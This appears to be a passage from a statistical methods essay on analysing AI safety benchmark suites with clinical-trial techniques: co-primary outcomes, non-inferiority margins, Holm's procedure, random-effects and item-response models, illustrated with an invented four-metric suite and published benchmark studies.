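The FDA calls outcomes co-primary if a drug must improve all of them to count as effective. Besides migraine drugs, it gives the example of combination vaccines, whose trials typically aim to show success against every pathogen the vaccine targets. In guidance that is not legally binding, the FDA recommends testing each co-primary outcome at the full significance level, with no correction. It does not accept a looser threshold, such as 0.06 or 0.07 instead of 0.05, to make up for the lost power. It also advises careful thought before using more than two co-primary outcomes.

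The rule is different when success on any one outcome would be enough. A burn treatment might speed up wound closure or reduce scarring, and either would be worthwhile. The treatment then has two chances to succeed, so the FDA expects a correction for multiple testing.

Another option is to combine the requirements within each patient. Trials of islet-cell transplants for type 1 diabetes can count a patient as a responder only if their HbA1c is normal and they no longer have hypoglycaemia, so each trial needs only one test. A benchmark could similarly pass an answer only if it is both accurate and harmless. This would not work across benchmarks that use different prompts, because a refusal of one prompt and an answer to another cannot be combined into a result for a single item.

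### The cost in power

Suppose an intervention improves every metric, and each benchmark has an 80% chance of detecting its gain. With four independent metrics, the chance that all four pass is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Each benchmark needs more items for the whole suite to have an 80% chance of passing. The last column below shows how many, as a multiple of the number that gives a single benchmark 80% power.

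| Metrics | Chance that all pass, at 80% power each | Power each needs for 80% overall | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 89% | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 41% | 95% | 1.7 times |
| 10 | 11% | 98% | 2.2 times |

The loss of power is smaller in many trials because patients who do well on one outcome often do well on the others. Sampling errors on benchmarks with separate items are not correlated in this way.

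A test that requires improvement on every metric has far less power than one that looks for improvement on at least one. Vickerstaff, Ambler and Omar (2020), in *A comparison of methods for analysing multiple outcome measures*, use the term disjunctive power for the chance of detecting at least one true effect. For the four benchmarks above, disjunctive power is 97%, even after dividing the significance threshold by four.

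If every metric must improve, one insensitive benchmark limits the suite's chance of passing. With 800 items, the invented truthfulness benchmark has only about a 50% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points, so the suite has at most about a 50% chance of passing. Raising the benchmark's power to 80% would take about 1,850 items. If the training has no effect on truthfulness, the metric will pass only 5% of the time, however many items it has. But a developer who trains a model to resist jailbreaks may not expect or need it to become more truthful. It may be enough that truthfulness does not get noticeably worse.

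### Benefit somewhere and no material harm

Tamhane and Logan describe a test for this weaker claim, and Tamhane (2004), in *A superiority-equivalence approach to one-sided tests on multiple endpoints in clinical trials*, develops it further. For each metric, the developer chooses a non-inferiority margin, Δₖ, which is the smallest loss that would be unacceptable. The hypotheses are

null: δₖ ≤ −Δₖ for at least one k, or δₖ ≤ 0 for every k

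alternative: δₖ > −Δₖ for every k, and δₖ > 0 for at least one k

The first part of the test checks each metric for non-inferiority, which means ruling out a loss as large as the margin. A metric passes at the 5% level if

(δ̂ₖ + Δₖ) / sₖ > 1.645

or, equivalently, if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely above −Δₖ. Every metric has to pass. The second part looks for benefit on at least one metric. It can use a pooled test or check whether any single metric is significant after dividing the threshold by K. Each part can use the full 5% level because the intervention has to pass both.

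With a margin of 2 points on every metric, the invented suite gives these results:

| Metric | Effect (points) | 90% interval | Improvement shown? | 2-point loss ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-request refusal | +12 | 8.7 to 15.3 | yes | yes |
| Jailbreak resistance | +10 | 5.3 to 14.7 | yes | yes |
| Truthfulness | +2 | −0.01 to 4.0 | no | yes |
| Answering harmless requests | −5 | −7.2 to −2.8 | no | no |

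Truthfulness no longer prevents the intervention from passing, because the data rule out a 2-point loss. The evidence of benefit on harmful-request refusal is also strong enough to satisfy the second part of the test. But the intervention still fails on harmless requests, where the whole interval lies below −2, so testing more items would be unlikely to change the result.

A non-inferiority test rules out only losses as large as the margin. To claim that a metric stayed the same, a developer needs both of the one-sided tests used for equivalence, the second of which rules out gains that large. With a 2-point margin, truthfulness would fail the second test because the true gain could be as large as 4 points. Most safety claims don't need the second test, since a larger gain in truthfulness would be welcome.

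The combined test can be conservative, meaning that its true error rate is below the nominal one. Suppose an intervention has no effect on any of four independent metrics, and each metric has an 80% chance of passing the non-inferiority test, which rules out a loss as large as its margin. The test for benefit gives a false positive about 5% of the time, but a false claim also requires all four metrics to pass the non-inferiority test, so the overall error rate is 2.5%. *A Direct Approach to Simultaneous Tests of Superiority and Noninferiority* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations in which most existing methods for this problem were very conservative.

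Tamhane and Logan apply the same reasoning to more complicated claims. The analyst writes the claim as the alternative hypothesis, takes its opposite as the null hypothesis, and tests each required part at the full significance level. For example, a developer might claim that the model became better at refusing harmful requests or resisting jailbreaks, and that neither truthfulness nor performance on harmless requests fell by 2 points or more. This claim needs a pooled test of the first two metrics and a non-inferiority test of each of the others. In the invented suite, only the test for harmless requests fails.

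### Who sets the margins, and when

The result depends heavily on the margins, and developers have an interest in wide ones. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) addresses the corresponding problem for drugs in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). A company that wants to show its new drug is not much worse than an existing one has to explain what loss would be clinically acceptable. The EMA recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, especially when evidence is sparse.

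In a safety suite, a loss on a metric may harm people other than the developer's customers. Over-refusal hurts users with harmless requests, so they and the businesses serving them could help set the margin for over-refusal. Weaker jailbreak resistance can harm people who never use the model, which is a reason to involve outside safety evaluators or a regulator. The margins need not be equal, because a 2-point loss increases failures by a fifth on a metric that starts at 90% but triples them on one that starts at 99%.

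When a company is planning a trial, the EMA does not let it justify a wider margin by an expected advantage elsewhere. It accepts that a modest loss of efficacy may be acceptable in the final assessment of benefits and risks, once the trial has demonstrated that advantage. The same reasoning applies to a developer who cites a large gain in jailbreak resistance to justify a wider margin for harmless requests. Weighing the loss in a separate step exposes a trade-off that a passing result under the wider margin would hide.

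Margins chosen after the results are known provide little protection. The data from the invented suite rule out a loss of more than 7.2 points on harmless requests, so a developer who had seen this result could announce a margin of 8 points and pass. The EMA strongly discourages margins set or changed afterwards, because it is hard to show convincingly that the data did not influence them. It also warns against rescuing a trial that failed to show superiority by presenting it as a non-inferiority trial.

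Small benchmarks give researchers a reason to choose wide margins even before they see the results. If 22 harmless requests had improved and 22 had got worse, the score would have stayed at 90%, but the result would not have ruled out a 2-point loss (z = 1.51). If there were no true change and items varied this much, the benchmark would need about 1,400 items to have an 80% chance of ruling out that loss. With the existing 500 items, the margin would have to be 3.3 points for the same chance of passing. The EMA rejects choosing an "arbitrary achievable margin" in this situation, and expects companies to acknowledge that a trial of feasible size cannot demonstrate what they want to claim.

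Even a margin set in advance can be easy to pass if the benchmark is insensitive. Adding 1,500 easy requests that the model answers correctly both before and after training would reduce the measured loss on harmless requests from 5 points to 1.25. The result would then pass the 2-point margin (z = 2.24), although the model's answers to the original 500 requests had not changed. A judge that overlooked half of the unnecessary refusals would also halve the measured loss. The EMA describes this problem as a lack of assay sensitivity, where assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists. Insensitivity makes it easier to falsely claim non-inferiority, though not superiority. The developer therefore needs to choose the items and the judge in advance, along with the margin.

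Drug companies often use non-inferiority tests to show that a new drug works without giving anyone a placebo. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) covers this design. In an example from the EMA, an existing drug was 13 points better than placebo in past trials, with a 95% interval from 10 to 16. If the benefit is cautiously taken to be 10 points, the low end of that interval, a new drug that is at most 4 points worse would preserve at least 60% of it. A developer replacing one safety training method with a cheaper one could set a margin in the same way, but preserving 60% of a benefit does not by itself make the loss acceptable.

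This method assumes that the existing drug still works as well as it once did. Researchers can check this by including a placebo group in the trial, but withholding an effective treatment from patients is often hard to justify. AI developers can usually check more easily, by running the suite on a version of the model that has had neither kind of training.

### From the whole suite to single metrics

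A developer who cannot claim improvement on every metric may still want to name the metrics that improved. Reporting every metric that passes its own test at the 5% level is too lenient, because the risk of at least one false claim grows with the number of metrics.

Closed testing keeps this risk at 5%. For every possible group of metrics, from single metrics to the whole suite, the analyst tests the null hypothesis that no metric in the group improved. The analyst claims benefit on a metric only if the test rejects the null hypothesis for every group containing that metric. Four metrics form 15 groups, and each metric belongs to eight of them.

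This works because a false claim about any metric that truly did not improve would require rejecting the null hypothesis for the group of all such metrics. That hypothesis is true, and a valid test rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time, so the chance of making even one false claim is also at most 5%.

Holm's procedure is the simplest version. For a group of m metrics, it rejects the null hypothesis if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/m. The analyst does not have to test all 15 groups, because comparing the ordered p-values with a series of thresholds gives the same result. In the invented suite, the steps are:

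1. Harmful-request refusal has the smallest one-sided p-value, about 0.000000002. This is below 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so the developer can claim improvement.
2. Jailbreak resistance has a p-value of 0.0003. Only three metrics remain, so the threshold is 0.05/3 = 0.0167, and the developer can claim improvement here too.
3. Truthfulness has a p-value of 0.051, above 0.05/2 = 0.025. The procedure stops, and the developer makes no claim about truthfulness or harmless requests.

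The threshold can rise after each success because the first result has already settled every group that contains harmful-request refusal, leaving groups of at most three metrics.

Closed testing can also use a pooled test for each group, but in the invented suite it then supports no claim about any single metric. The pooled value for the whole suite is 3.61, well above the threshold. But harmful-request refusal and harmless requests together give 1.50, which blocks the claim about refusal, and jailbreak resistance and harmless requests together give −0.22, which blocks the claim about jailbreaks. Truthfulness fails when tested alone. The gains outweigh the loss on harmless requests in the suite as a whole, but in the smaller groups that loss cancels too much of the evidence.

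Pooling does better when every metric improves modestly. Suppose all four metrics have z-values of 1.8. Holm's procedure supports no claims, because its first threshold requires a z-value of at least 2.24. The pooled z-value is 2.5 for every pair and higher for larger groups, so the developer can claim improvement on all four metrics. Hochberg's procedure, which the FDA also describes, gives the same result. It starts with the largest p-value, and if that is below 0.05, every metric counts as improved. Unlike Holm's procedure, it is not valid for every pattern of correlation, but it is valid for independent estimates.

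For each group, Tamhane and Logan use both the smallest p-value and O'Brien's OLS test, and adjust for taking the better of the two results. In their simulations, this hybrid was less sensitive to the pattern of effects than either test alone. It was especially useful when the outcomes had low correlations and similar effects, and lost very little power in other cases.

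## Summarising effects that differ between metrics

An analyst who rejects the hypothesis that the effects are equal can still report each one separately, and for four metrics that may be enough. With dozens of metrics, readers need a shorter summary. This can be an average of the effects with weights the analyst chooses, a division of the metrics into groups, or an estimate of how widely the effects vary around their mean.

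### Weighted averages and hidden weights

A weighted average does not require equal effects. If the weights wₖ add up to 1 and the estimates are independent, then

average effect = Σwₖδ̂ₖ

standard error = √(Σwₖ²sₖ²)

In the invented suite, the result depends heavily on the source of the weights. The percentages below are the weights on harmful-request refusal, jailbreak resistance, truthfulness and harmless requests, in that order.

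| Source of weights | Weights | Average effect (points) | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | +4.75 | 0.99 | 4.8 |
| Number of items | 20%, 15%, 40%, 25% | +3.45 | 0.84 | 4.1 |
| Precision (1/sₖ²) | 15%, 7%, 42%, 36% | +1.61 | 0.79 | 2.0 |
| Importance to a product with mostly harmless requests | 15%, 15%, 20%, 50% | +1.20 | 0.88 | 1.4 |

An analyst who pools all the items and computes one pass rate weights each benchmark by its item count, which is easy to do by accident. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.84 on 6,768 reasoning items and 0.47 on 1,257 coding items. The pass rate over all the items is 0.78, while the plain average of the two scores is 0.655. Item counts would be sensible weights if users asked reasoning questions five times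 as often as coding questions, but they usually reflect only how many items each benchmark's creators managed to collect.

Precision weights are better justified, but only when the effects are equal, because every metric then estimates the same number and the less noisy metrics estimate it more precisely. When the effects differ, a metric's low noise is not a reason to give it more weight.

Duplicate benchmarks also change the weights. Suppose the developer adds two more jailbreak benchmarks to the invented suite, and both scores rise by 10 points. The plain average of the six effects is 6.5 points instead of 4.75, although the model's behaviour is the same, because jailbreak resistance now has half of the total weight and each of the other behaviours has a sixth. Duplicates can also lower the average. If the developer instead added four benchmarks of harmless requests to the original suite,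 each showing the same 5-point loss, the average would be slightly negative.

The developer can avoid this by averaging the benchmarks for each behaviour first and then weighting the behaviours. *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) compares code-writing models and leaves out the F1 score because it is calculated from precision and recall, which are already included. Overlap between two jailbreak benchmarks is harder to see, because different prompts can test nearly the same weakness.

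### Sorting outcomes into two groups

An average says nothing about which metrics improved most. Guo and Bandeen-Roche (2005), in *Modeling differentiated treatment effects for multiple outcomes data*, propose a compromise between one effect for all outcomes and a separate effect for each. Their model allows two sizes of effect. Leaving out patient characteristics such as age, it is

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + (β₁ + bⱼβ)Tᵢ + eᵢⱼ

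Here yᵢⱼ is the change in outcome j for patient i since the start of the trial, β₀ is the average change without treatment, and Tᵢ again marks the treated patients. The model assumes that each bⱼ is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The treatment effect is β₁ on outcomes where bⱼ = 0 and β₁ + β on outcomes where bⱼ = 1.

The groups are unobserved, so the fitting procedure alternates between simulating many plausible groupings from the current estimates and re-estimating the effects and p from those groupings. It stops when the estimates stabilise. Each outcome then has a probability of belonging to each group.

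Guo and Bandeen-Roche applied the model to 174 patients with schizophrenia who took either risperidone or a placebo. Doctors rated 16 symptoms from 1 to 7. Compared with placebo, the drug reduced one group of symptoms by an estimated 0.86 points and the other by 0.51. It seemed to work better on tension and anxiety than on depression. The difference of 0.35 points had a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.60, but the share of symptoms in the less affected group could have been anywhere from 9% to 87%.

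That share is hard to estimate precisely from few outcomes, however many patients take part. In simulations, the 95% intervals for the share contained the true value only 85% to 91% of the time with 15 outcomes, and about 95% of the time with 30. With four metrics, even an analyst who knew that two belonged to each group would have an interval from 7% to 93%.

The model also assumes that untreated patients change by the same average amount on every outcome. Guo and Bandeen-Roche acknowledge that this assumption can fail, for example if patients with extreme initial scores drift back towards the average more on some symptoms than on others. Their preliminary test of equal effects (p = 0.039) also depends on this assumption, because it compares changes across symptoms in treated patients only.

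A simplified version for the invented suite tries every way of dividing the four metrics into two groups, assuming a common effect within each group. The best-fitting division puts harmful-request refusal with jailbreak resistance (estimated effect 0.24 baseline SDs) and truthfulness with harmless requests (−0.01). A developer could summarise this as a clear gain on two metrics and no change on the others, which would hide the loss on harmless requests. Even this division fits poorly (Q = 17.5 on two degrees of freedom, p = 0.0002). The suite needs at least three groups, which is barely simpler than reporting all four metrics separately.

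### Effects that vary around a mean

A random-effects model gives every metric its own effect and describes how far the effects spread. Researchers mostly use it in meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies. With metrics in place of studies, the model has two parts:

ψₖ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

ψ̂ₖ ~ Normal(ψₖ, sₖ²)

The true standardised effects ψₖ vary around a mean μ with standard deviation τ. Each estimate ψ̂ₖ differs from its true effect by sampling error, and sₖ is now measured in baseline SDs.

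A common method estimates τ from Cochran's Q, which measures how far the estimates lie from a common effect. If the true effects were equal, Q would be about K − 1 on average, so the excess indicates real variation. With wₖ = 1/sₖ²,

τ² = (Q − (K − 1)) / (Σwₖ − Σwₖ²/Σwₖ)

For the invented suite, τ² is (53.6 − 3)/1,837 = 0.0275, so τ is about 0.17. This estimate is rough because there are only four metrics. The method used for the interaction magnitude gives 0.19, and a 95% interval for τ runs from about 0.10 to 0.71.

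The analyst then averages the effects with new weights, 1/(sₖ² + τ²). Since τ² is much larger than any squared standard error, the weights are almost equal, between 24% and 26%. Under the common-effect model, truthfulness alone had 55% of the weight. The estimated mean is 0.08 with a standard error of 0.09, so the data are compatible with a mean effect of zero.

The global test, a standardised Wei-Lachin test, gave a very different impression, with a p-value of 0.00008, although the average effect behind it was also 0.08. The standard error of that average was only 0.02, because the test treats the four metrics as fixed and allows only for the choice of items. If the developer wrote new items for the same four benchmarks, the average would almost certainly be positive again. The random-effects standard error also allows for the choice of metrics, and the average could easily be negative with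 four other metrics of the same general kind.

Adding items barely reduces this second kind of uncertainty. Even with unlimited items on each of the four benchmarks, the standard error would stay near 0.17/√4, or 0.08. To show that a mean effect of 0.08 differs from zero, the developer would need about 17 metrics whose effects vary as much as these.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, find a similar limit when comparing AI agents. Part of a model's advantage on one benchmark does not carry over to others, and adding tasks to that benchmark cannot average out this variation. They project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75.

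### Predicting the effect on a new metric

The mean effect can be a poor guide to the effect on any single metric. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, call the mean an "incomplete summary" and show why with two sets of results. One is eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, with no detectable variation between their effects. The other is 80 artificial studies whose effects vary widely in size and direction. A random-effects analysis gives both sets the same mean and standard error, although a doctor should draw very different conclusions from them.

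They recommend adding a prediction interval, which is a range for the true effect in a new study, or here on a new metric:

μ̂ ± t × √(τ² + SE(μ̂)²)

The multiplier t comes from a t distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom. With four metrics it is 4.30, and the interval for the invented suite is

0.08 ± 4.30 × √(0.0275 + 0.0074) = −0.72 to 0.89

The true effect on a fifth metric could therefore be a large loss or a large gain. The range also includes impossible values, since a metric that starts above 56% cannot rise by 0.89 baseline SDs.

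Much of this width comes from the multiplier. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes the t distribution as an "ad hoc modification" to allow for uncertainty about τ. With the normal multiplier of 1.96, the interval would run from −0.28 to 0.45. Without harmless requests, the three remaining effects are more alike and the estimate of τ falls to 0.13, but the multiplier rises to 12.7, so the interval widens to between −1.7 and 2.1.

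Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated meta-analyses with as few as three studies. They report that the prediction interval does not keep its nominal 95% coverage when there are few studies. They also correct the common misreading that any one 95% interval captures 95% of true effects. Even a method with the right coverage does so only on average over many meta-analyses, and a single interval may capture far fewer. With four metrics, the interval is mainly a reason not to promise a benefit on the next benchmark.

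### What population do benchmarks come from?

A prediction for "metrics like these" depends on which metrics count as similar. Developers choose from published benchmarks rather than sampling at random from all possible safety tests. They often pick benchmarks because they are well known, cheap to run or related to what the model was trained to do. If developers favour benchmarks on which they expect a gain, the estimated mean effect will be too high for other behaviours.

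Higgins and colleagues answer a similar objection about clinical studies. Researchers design each study in response to earlier ones, so the studies are not a random sample, and the population of effects they would be drawn from is imaginary. The model can instead assume exchangeability, a judgement that the effects are probably similar but that nobody can predict which will be larger.

This defence is weak for a suite that includes both harmful and harmless requests. The developer expected over-refusal, so the effects were never exchangeable. Assuming exchangeability within each kind of behaviour is more reasonable. A suite with ten jailbreak benchmarks and ten over-refusal benchmarks could be summarised with a separate mean and spread for each kind. The invented suite has only one metric for harmless requests, so we cannot estimate how much effects on such requests vary.

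Hardy and colleagues treat benchmarks as a sample of contemporary agent evaluations, and say that results for new benchmarks of that kind do not show how models perform in all real-world uses.

### Tools for AI evaluations

Ackerman and colleagues built software that combines results without modelling how effects vary. If several metrics score the same answers, the software puts each metric on a standard scale, reverses those where lower is better, and averages the metrics for each item, using importance weights if the user supplies them. It then compares two systems' averages with an ordinary significance test.

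When the datasets contain different items, the software tests each dataset separately and combines the p-values with an adjusted form of the harmonic mean, K/Σ(1/pₖ). It also averages the effect sizes, giving more weight to datasets with less variable data. The average relies on the effects being similar, but the combined p-value does not, because it tests for a difference on at least one dataset.

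In the invented suite, the unadjusted harmonic mean of the two-sided p-values is 0.000000015. This value comes almost entirely from harmful-request refusal, and it would be the same if that metric had fallen by 12 points instead of rising. The average effect size would be only about 0.09 because the loss cancels some of the gains. In the code-writing comparison, Ackerman and colleagues combined the p-values across four programming languages and found that all 15 models differed significantly from one another.

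Hierarchical Bayesian models take the random-effects approach. They start with prior distributions, which describe what values are plausible before seeing the data, and update them with the results. In the model that Luettgau and colleagues fit to the coding and reasoning scores, each domain has its own log odds of a correct answer, drawn from a normal distribution around an overall mean. The model therefore assumes that the domains are related but not equal. Its estimate of overall performance lies midway between coding and reasoning, even though the two domains have different numbers of items.

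With only two domains, the prior for the spread between them matters a lot. Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that puts 95% probability on a standard deviation below 0.2 in log odds, although the two domain scores differ by about 1.8. Each domain has over a thousand items, so the domain scores hardly depend on this choice, but a prediction for a third domain would depend on it.

They also treat two models as equivalent if the narrower of the models' 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule needs care because a very small benchmark can produce an interval wide enough to contain almost any other, so less data can make equivalence easier to claim. An equivalence margin avoids this problem.

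Hierarchical models also adjust the individual estimates by pulling each one towards the mean, a process called partial pooling. The noisier an estimate is relative to τ, the further it moves:

adjusted effect = ψ̂ₖ + [sₖ²/(sₖ² + τ²)] × (μ̂ − ψ̂ₖ)

Fitting a hierarchical model to the effects improves estimates on average if the effects are exchangeable. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which two models differ on three tasks, one of which has few questions and so gives a noisy estimate. Resampling the data gave a 95% interval of −0.059 to 0.0097, which included zero, so the difference was not detected. The hierarchical model reduced the influence of the noisy task.

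Partial pooling can also hide harm. In the invented suite, it shrinks the estimated loss on harmless requests only from 5 points to 4.5. With a seventh as many items, it would shrink the estimate to 1.9 points, because pooling counts the gains in refusal and jailbreak resistance as evidence that the loss on harmless requests is smaller than measured.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used partial pooling for the effects of an intervention rather than for the scores of a model. The trial compared beginners who had a language model with beginners who had only the internet on five tasks. The paper fitted one statistical model with unrelated effects for each task and another with partial pooling, and used the pooled one because it predicted held-out data better. Comparing predictions in this way is also useful for safety suites, though five tasks provide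 little information about the shape of the distribution of effects.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that hierarchical models are still rare in AI evaluation. It compared four methods on an agent benchmark and found that the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups of items.

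Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, let the data decide how much the domains should share. They give each language model an ability score in every domain and an overall score close to all of them. Their method minimises

Σ (misfit in domain t / number of items in domain t) + λ Σ (distance between domain t's scores and the overall scores)

Dividing by the number of items stops domains with many items from dominating. The setting λ controls how much information the domains share. When λ is zero, the method estimates each domain separately, and as λ grows towards infinity, the scores become the same in every domain. Xie and colleagues choose λ by testing how well the method predicts answers left out of the fitting at each value.

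The analysis covered 4,272 models and 56 MMLU subjects, each with 91 to 1,534 items. Most subjects ranked the models in nearly the same order, but college mathematics had a rank correlation of only 0.44 with the overall scores. Forcing all subjects to share one set of scores made 271 models fall by more than 1,000 places in the overall ranking. Their median rank dropped from 234 to 1,399.

The method assumes that models good at one subject tend to be good at others, which is different from assuming that an intervention affects all subjects similarly. The MMLU models ranged from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters, and larger models often do better in many subjects. Safety training on a single model can raise one score and lower another even if the two scores are strongly correlated across models. If a developer added the model to such an analysis twice, once as it was before training and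 once as it was after, sharing information between domains could make opposite effects look more alike.

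## Whether safety benchmarks measure a shared outcome

A common effect is most plausible when all the metrics measure the same thing. For example, four scales of recovery after a stroke can reasonably reflect one underlying state of the patient. The same reasoning applied to a benchmark suite assumes that every metric reflects one trait of the AI model, such as a general tendency to behave safely.

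### One trait behind several metrics

The latent-variable model described earlier, also called a factor model, expresses this assumption. Let Yₖ be an AI model's score on metric k, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and an SD of 1 across a large set of models. Then

Yₖ = bₖη + eₖ

where η is the trait, also in SD units, and eₖ is an error unrelated to it. On this scale the strength bₖ, called the loading, equals the correlation between the metric and the trait, so a metric that mostly measures something else has a loading near zero.

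If an intervention raises the trait by g and does nothing else, its standardised effect on metric k is

ψₖ = bₖg

If three metrics have loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and −0.7, raising the trait by half an SD produces effects of 0.45, 0.30 and −0.35. The effects are equal only if the loadings are equal, which requires every metric to measure the trait equally well. Loadings of opposite sign produce effects of opposite sign. These effects are in SDs across models, while those in the invented suite were in SDs across items, but changing the unit cannot change an effect's sign.

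The argument also suggests a better test than plain equality. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, prove that if a treatment acts only through the trait, then

ψⱼ / bⱼ = ψₖ / bₖ

for every pair of metrics. In the example, each ratio is 0.5. A treatment that affects one metric and leaves another unchanged would refute the assumption, provided both loadings differ from zero.

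They warn that a factor model can fit the correlations between metrics well even if the treatment does not act through the factor. The correlations describe how subjects differ, and a treatment could still change each metric separately. The same theorem applies to later events, so they used it to test whether one underlying trait explains the link between answers to a life satisfaction questionnaire and later deaths. If it did, each question's association with death would be proportional to its loading. The data gave strong evidence against this proportionality.

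### Effects that bypass the trait

Safety training can raise a score without changing the trait, for example by teaching the model to recognise the kind of prompt that one benchmark uses. Adding a direct effect, hₖ, for each metric allows for this:

ψₖ = bₖg + hₖ

Equal effects are weak evidence of a shared outcome. Suppose the intervention in the example also has a direct effect of 0.15 on the second metric, which raises its total effect from 0.30 to 0.45, the same as the first metric's. The two metrics now pass a test of equality, although a third of the second metric's gain comes from something other than the trait.

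A developer cannot separate the two sources using results from only one intervention. Even if the loadings are known, the developer would have to estimate K + 1 quantities (g and K direct effects) from K observed effects. Results from several interventions help, because interventions that act only through the trait should all change a given pair of metrics in the same ratio. Ades and colleagues tested this fixed-ratio model on antidepressant trials, and it fitted poorly.

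Direct effects can also differ between items in a single benchmark. A course on fractions, for instance, will raise scores on fraction questions more than on the rest of a mathematics test. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) studied such differences in drug-trial questionnaires in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*. In their simulations, ignoring the differences made standard errors as much as 50% too small. The paired standard errors in the invented suite already allow for them, because they are calculated from the changes on individual items.

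### Eight benchmarks and 192 models

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks to look for shared traits. They removed items on which every model got the same result, leaving 5,067 items. The last column of the table shows how the benchmarks grouped in the final analysis.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Judge | Items | Factor |
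|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | 1,318 | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text-similarity model | 817 | Truthfulness |
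| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Phrase matching | 520 | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests that may be harmful | Phrase matching | 200 | Contextual harm |

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates the ability of a student from the difficulty of a question. Here the AI models are the students. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model passes item j is

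P = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θ − dⱼ)))

where θ is the model's ability and dⱼ is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of passing. The discrimination, aⱼ, determines how quickly that chance changes with ability. If ability is one unit above the difficulty, the model passes 88% of the time when the discrimination is 2, but only 62% of the time when it is 0.5.

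"Ability" means only a tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards, which is refusing on HarmBench and answering on OR-Bench-Hard. An increase of g in ability raises the log odds of passing item j by aⱼg, where aⱼ is the item's discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, so even items from the same benchmark do not respond equally.

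They fitted this formula to each benchmark separately, which gave every model up to eight ability scores, and then ran a factor analysis on the scores. Of the 192 models, 169 had responses on all eight benchmarks. The factor analysis needed complete data, so it included only the 134 of these that also had a valid score from the judge on every item.

One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The one-factor model fitted badly. Its root mean square error of approximation was 0.32, and values below 0.06 conventionally count as a close fit. A second index compares each model with one in which the benchmarks are unrelated, and its value should exceed 0.95. The two-factor model scored 0.88 and the three-factor model scored 0.97.

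Within the first factor, abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so the two benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Both had strong negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to answer fewer harmless ones. Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) and a moderate one with contextual harm (0.65).

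The evidence against a single factor is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of factors. One version of the standard procedure for choosing the number retained three and another retained two, and no solution fitted closely on the first index. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted models directly to the individual items, one trait again did far worse than two, and adding a third brought a smaller improvement. They conclude that safety has at least two dimensions in these data, and they describe their factor names as summaries, not validated concepts. Although strictness and truthfulness had a near-zero correlation, the correlation between AHB and TruthfulQA was −0.56.

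The third factor may partly reflect how the benchmarks score answers. It consists of AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two that check for set phrases in a response. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a shared scoring format (multiple choice, exact matching or a language-model judge) predicted similar model rankings better than a shared concept did. The study tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of them suitable for the main analysis, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. Safety benchmarks in the same group often correlated weakly, and some correlations were negative.

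In their results too, models that scored better on refusal tended to score worse on over-refusal. Treating the two as separate traits, rather than one shared trait, improved predictions of individual answers more for this pair of concepts than for any other. However, the shared-trait model could not represent an inverse relationship, so the result is compatible with a single trait that runs from permissive to strict and has opposite loadings on the two kinds of benchmark.

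### What happens when a model becomes stricter

When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted one trait to all the items, the combined loadings were 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. If these loadings apply, an intervention that makes a model stricter by half a standard deviation and changes nothing else will have standardised effects of about 0.46, 0.45 and −0.32 on the three benchmarks.

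With enough items, an equality test will reject the hypothesis of equal effects across this suite, even though the intervention changed only one trait. This happens because the developer included a benchmark that rewards the opposite behaviour. A developer who ran only HarmBench and SORRY-Bench would see almost identical gains and could report that the intervention improved every metric alike.

Greater strictness could also explain all four results in the invented suite, including the loss on harmless requests. An equality test is more informative when limited to harmful-request refusal and jailbreak resistance, because these two plausibly measure a shared outcome and the earlier test found no clear difference between them.

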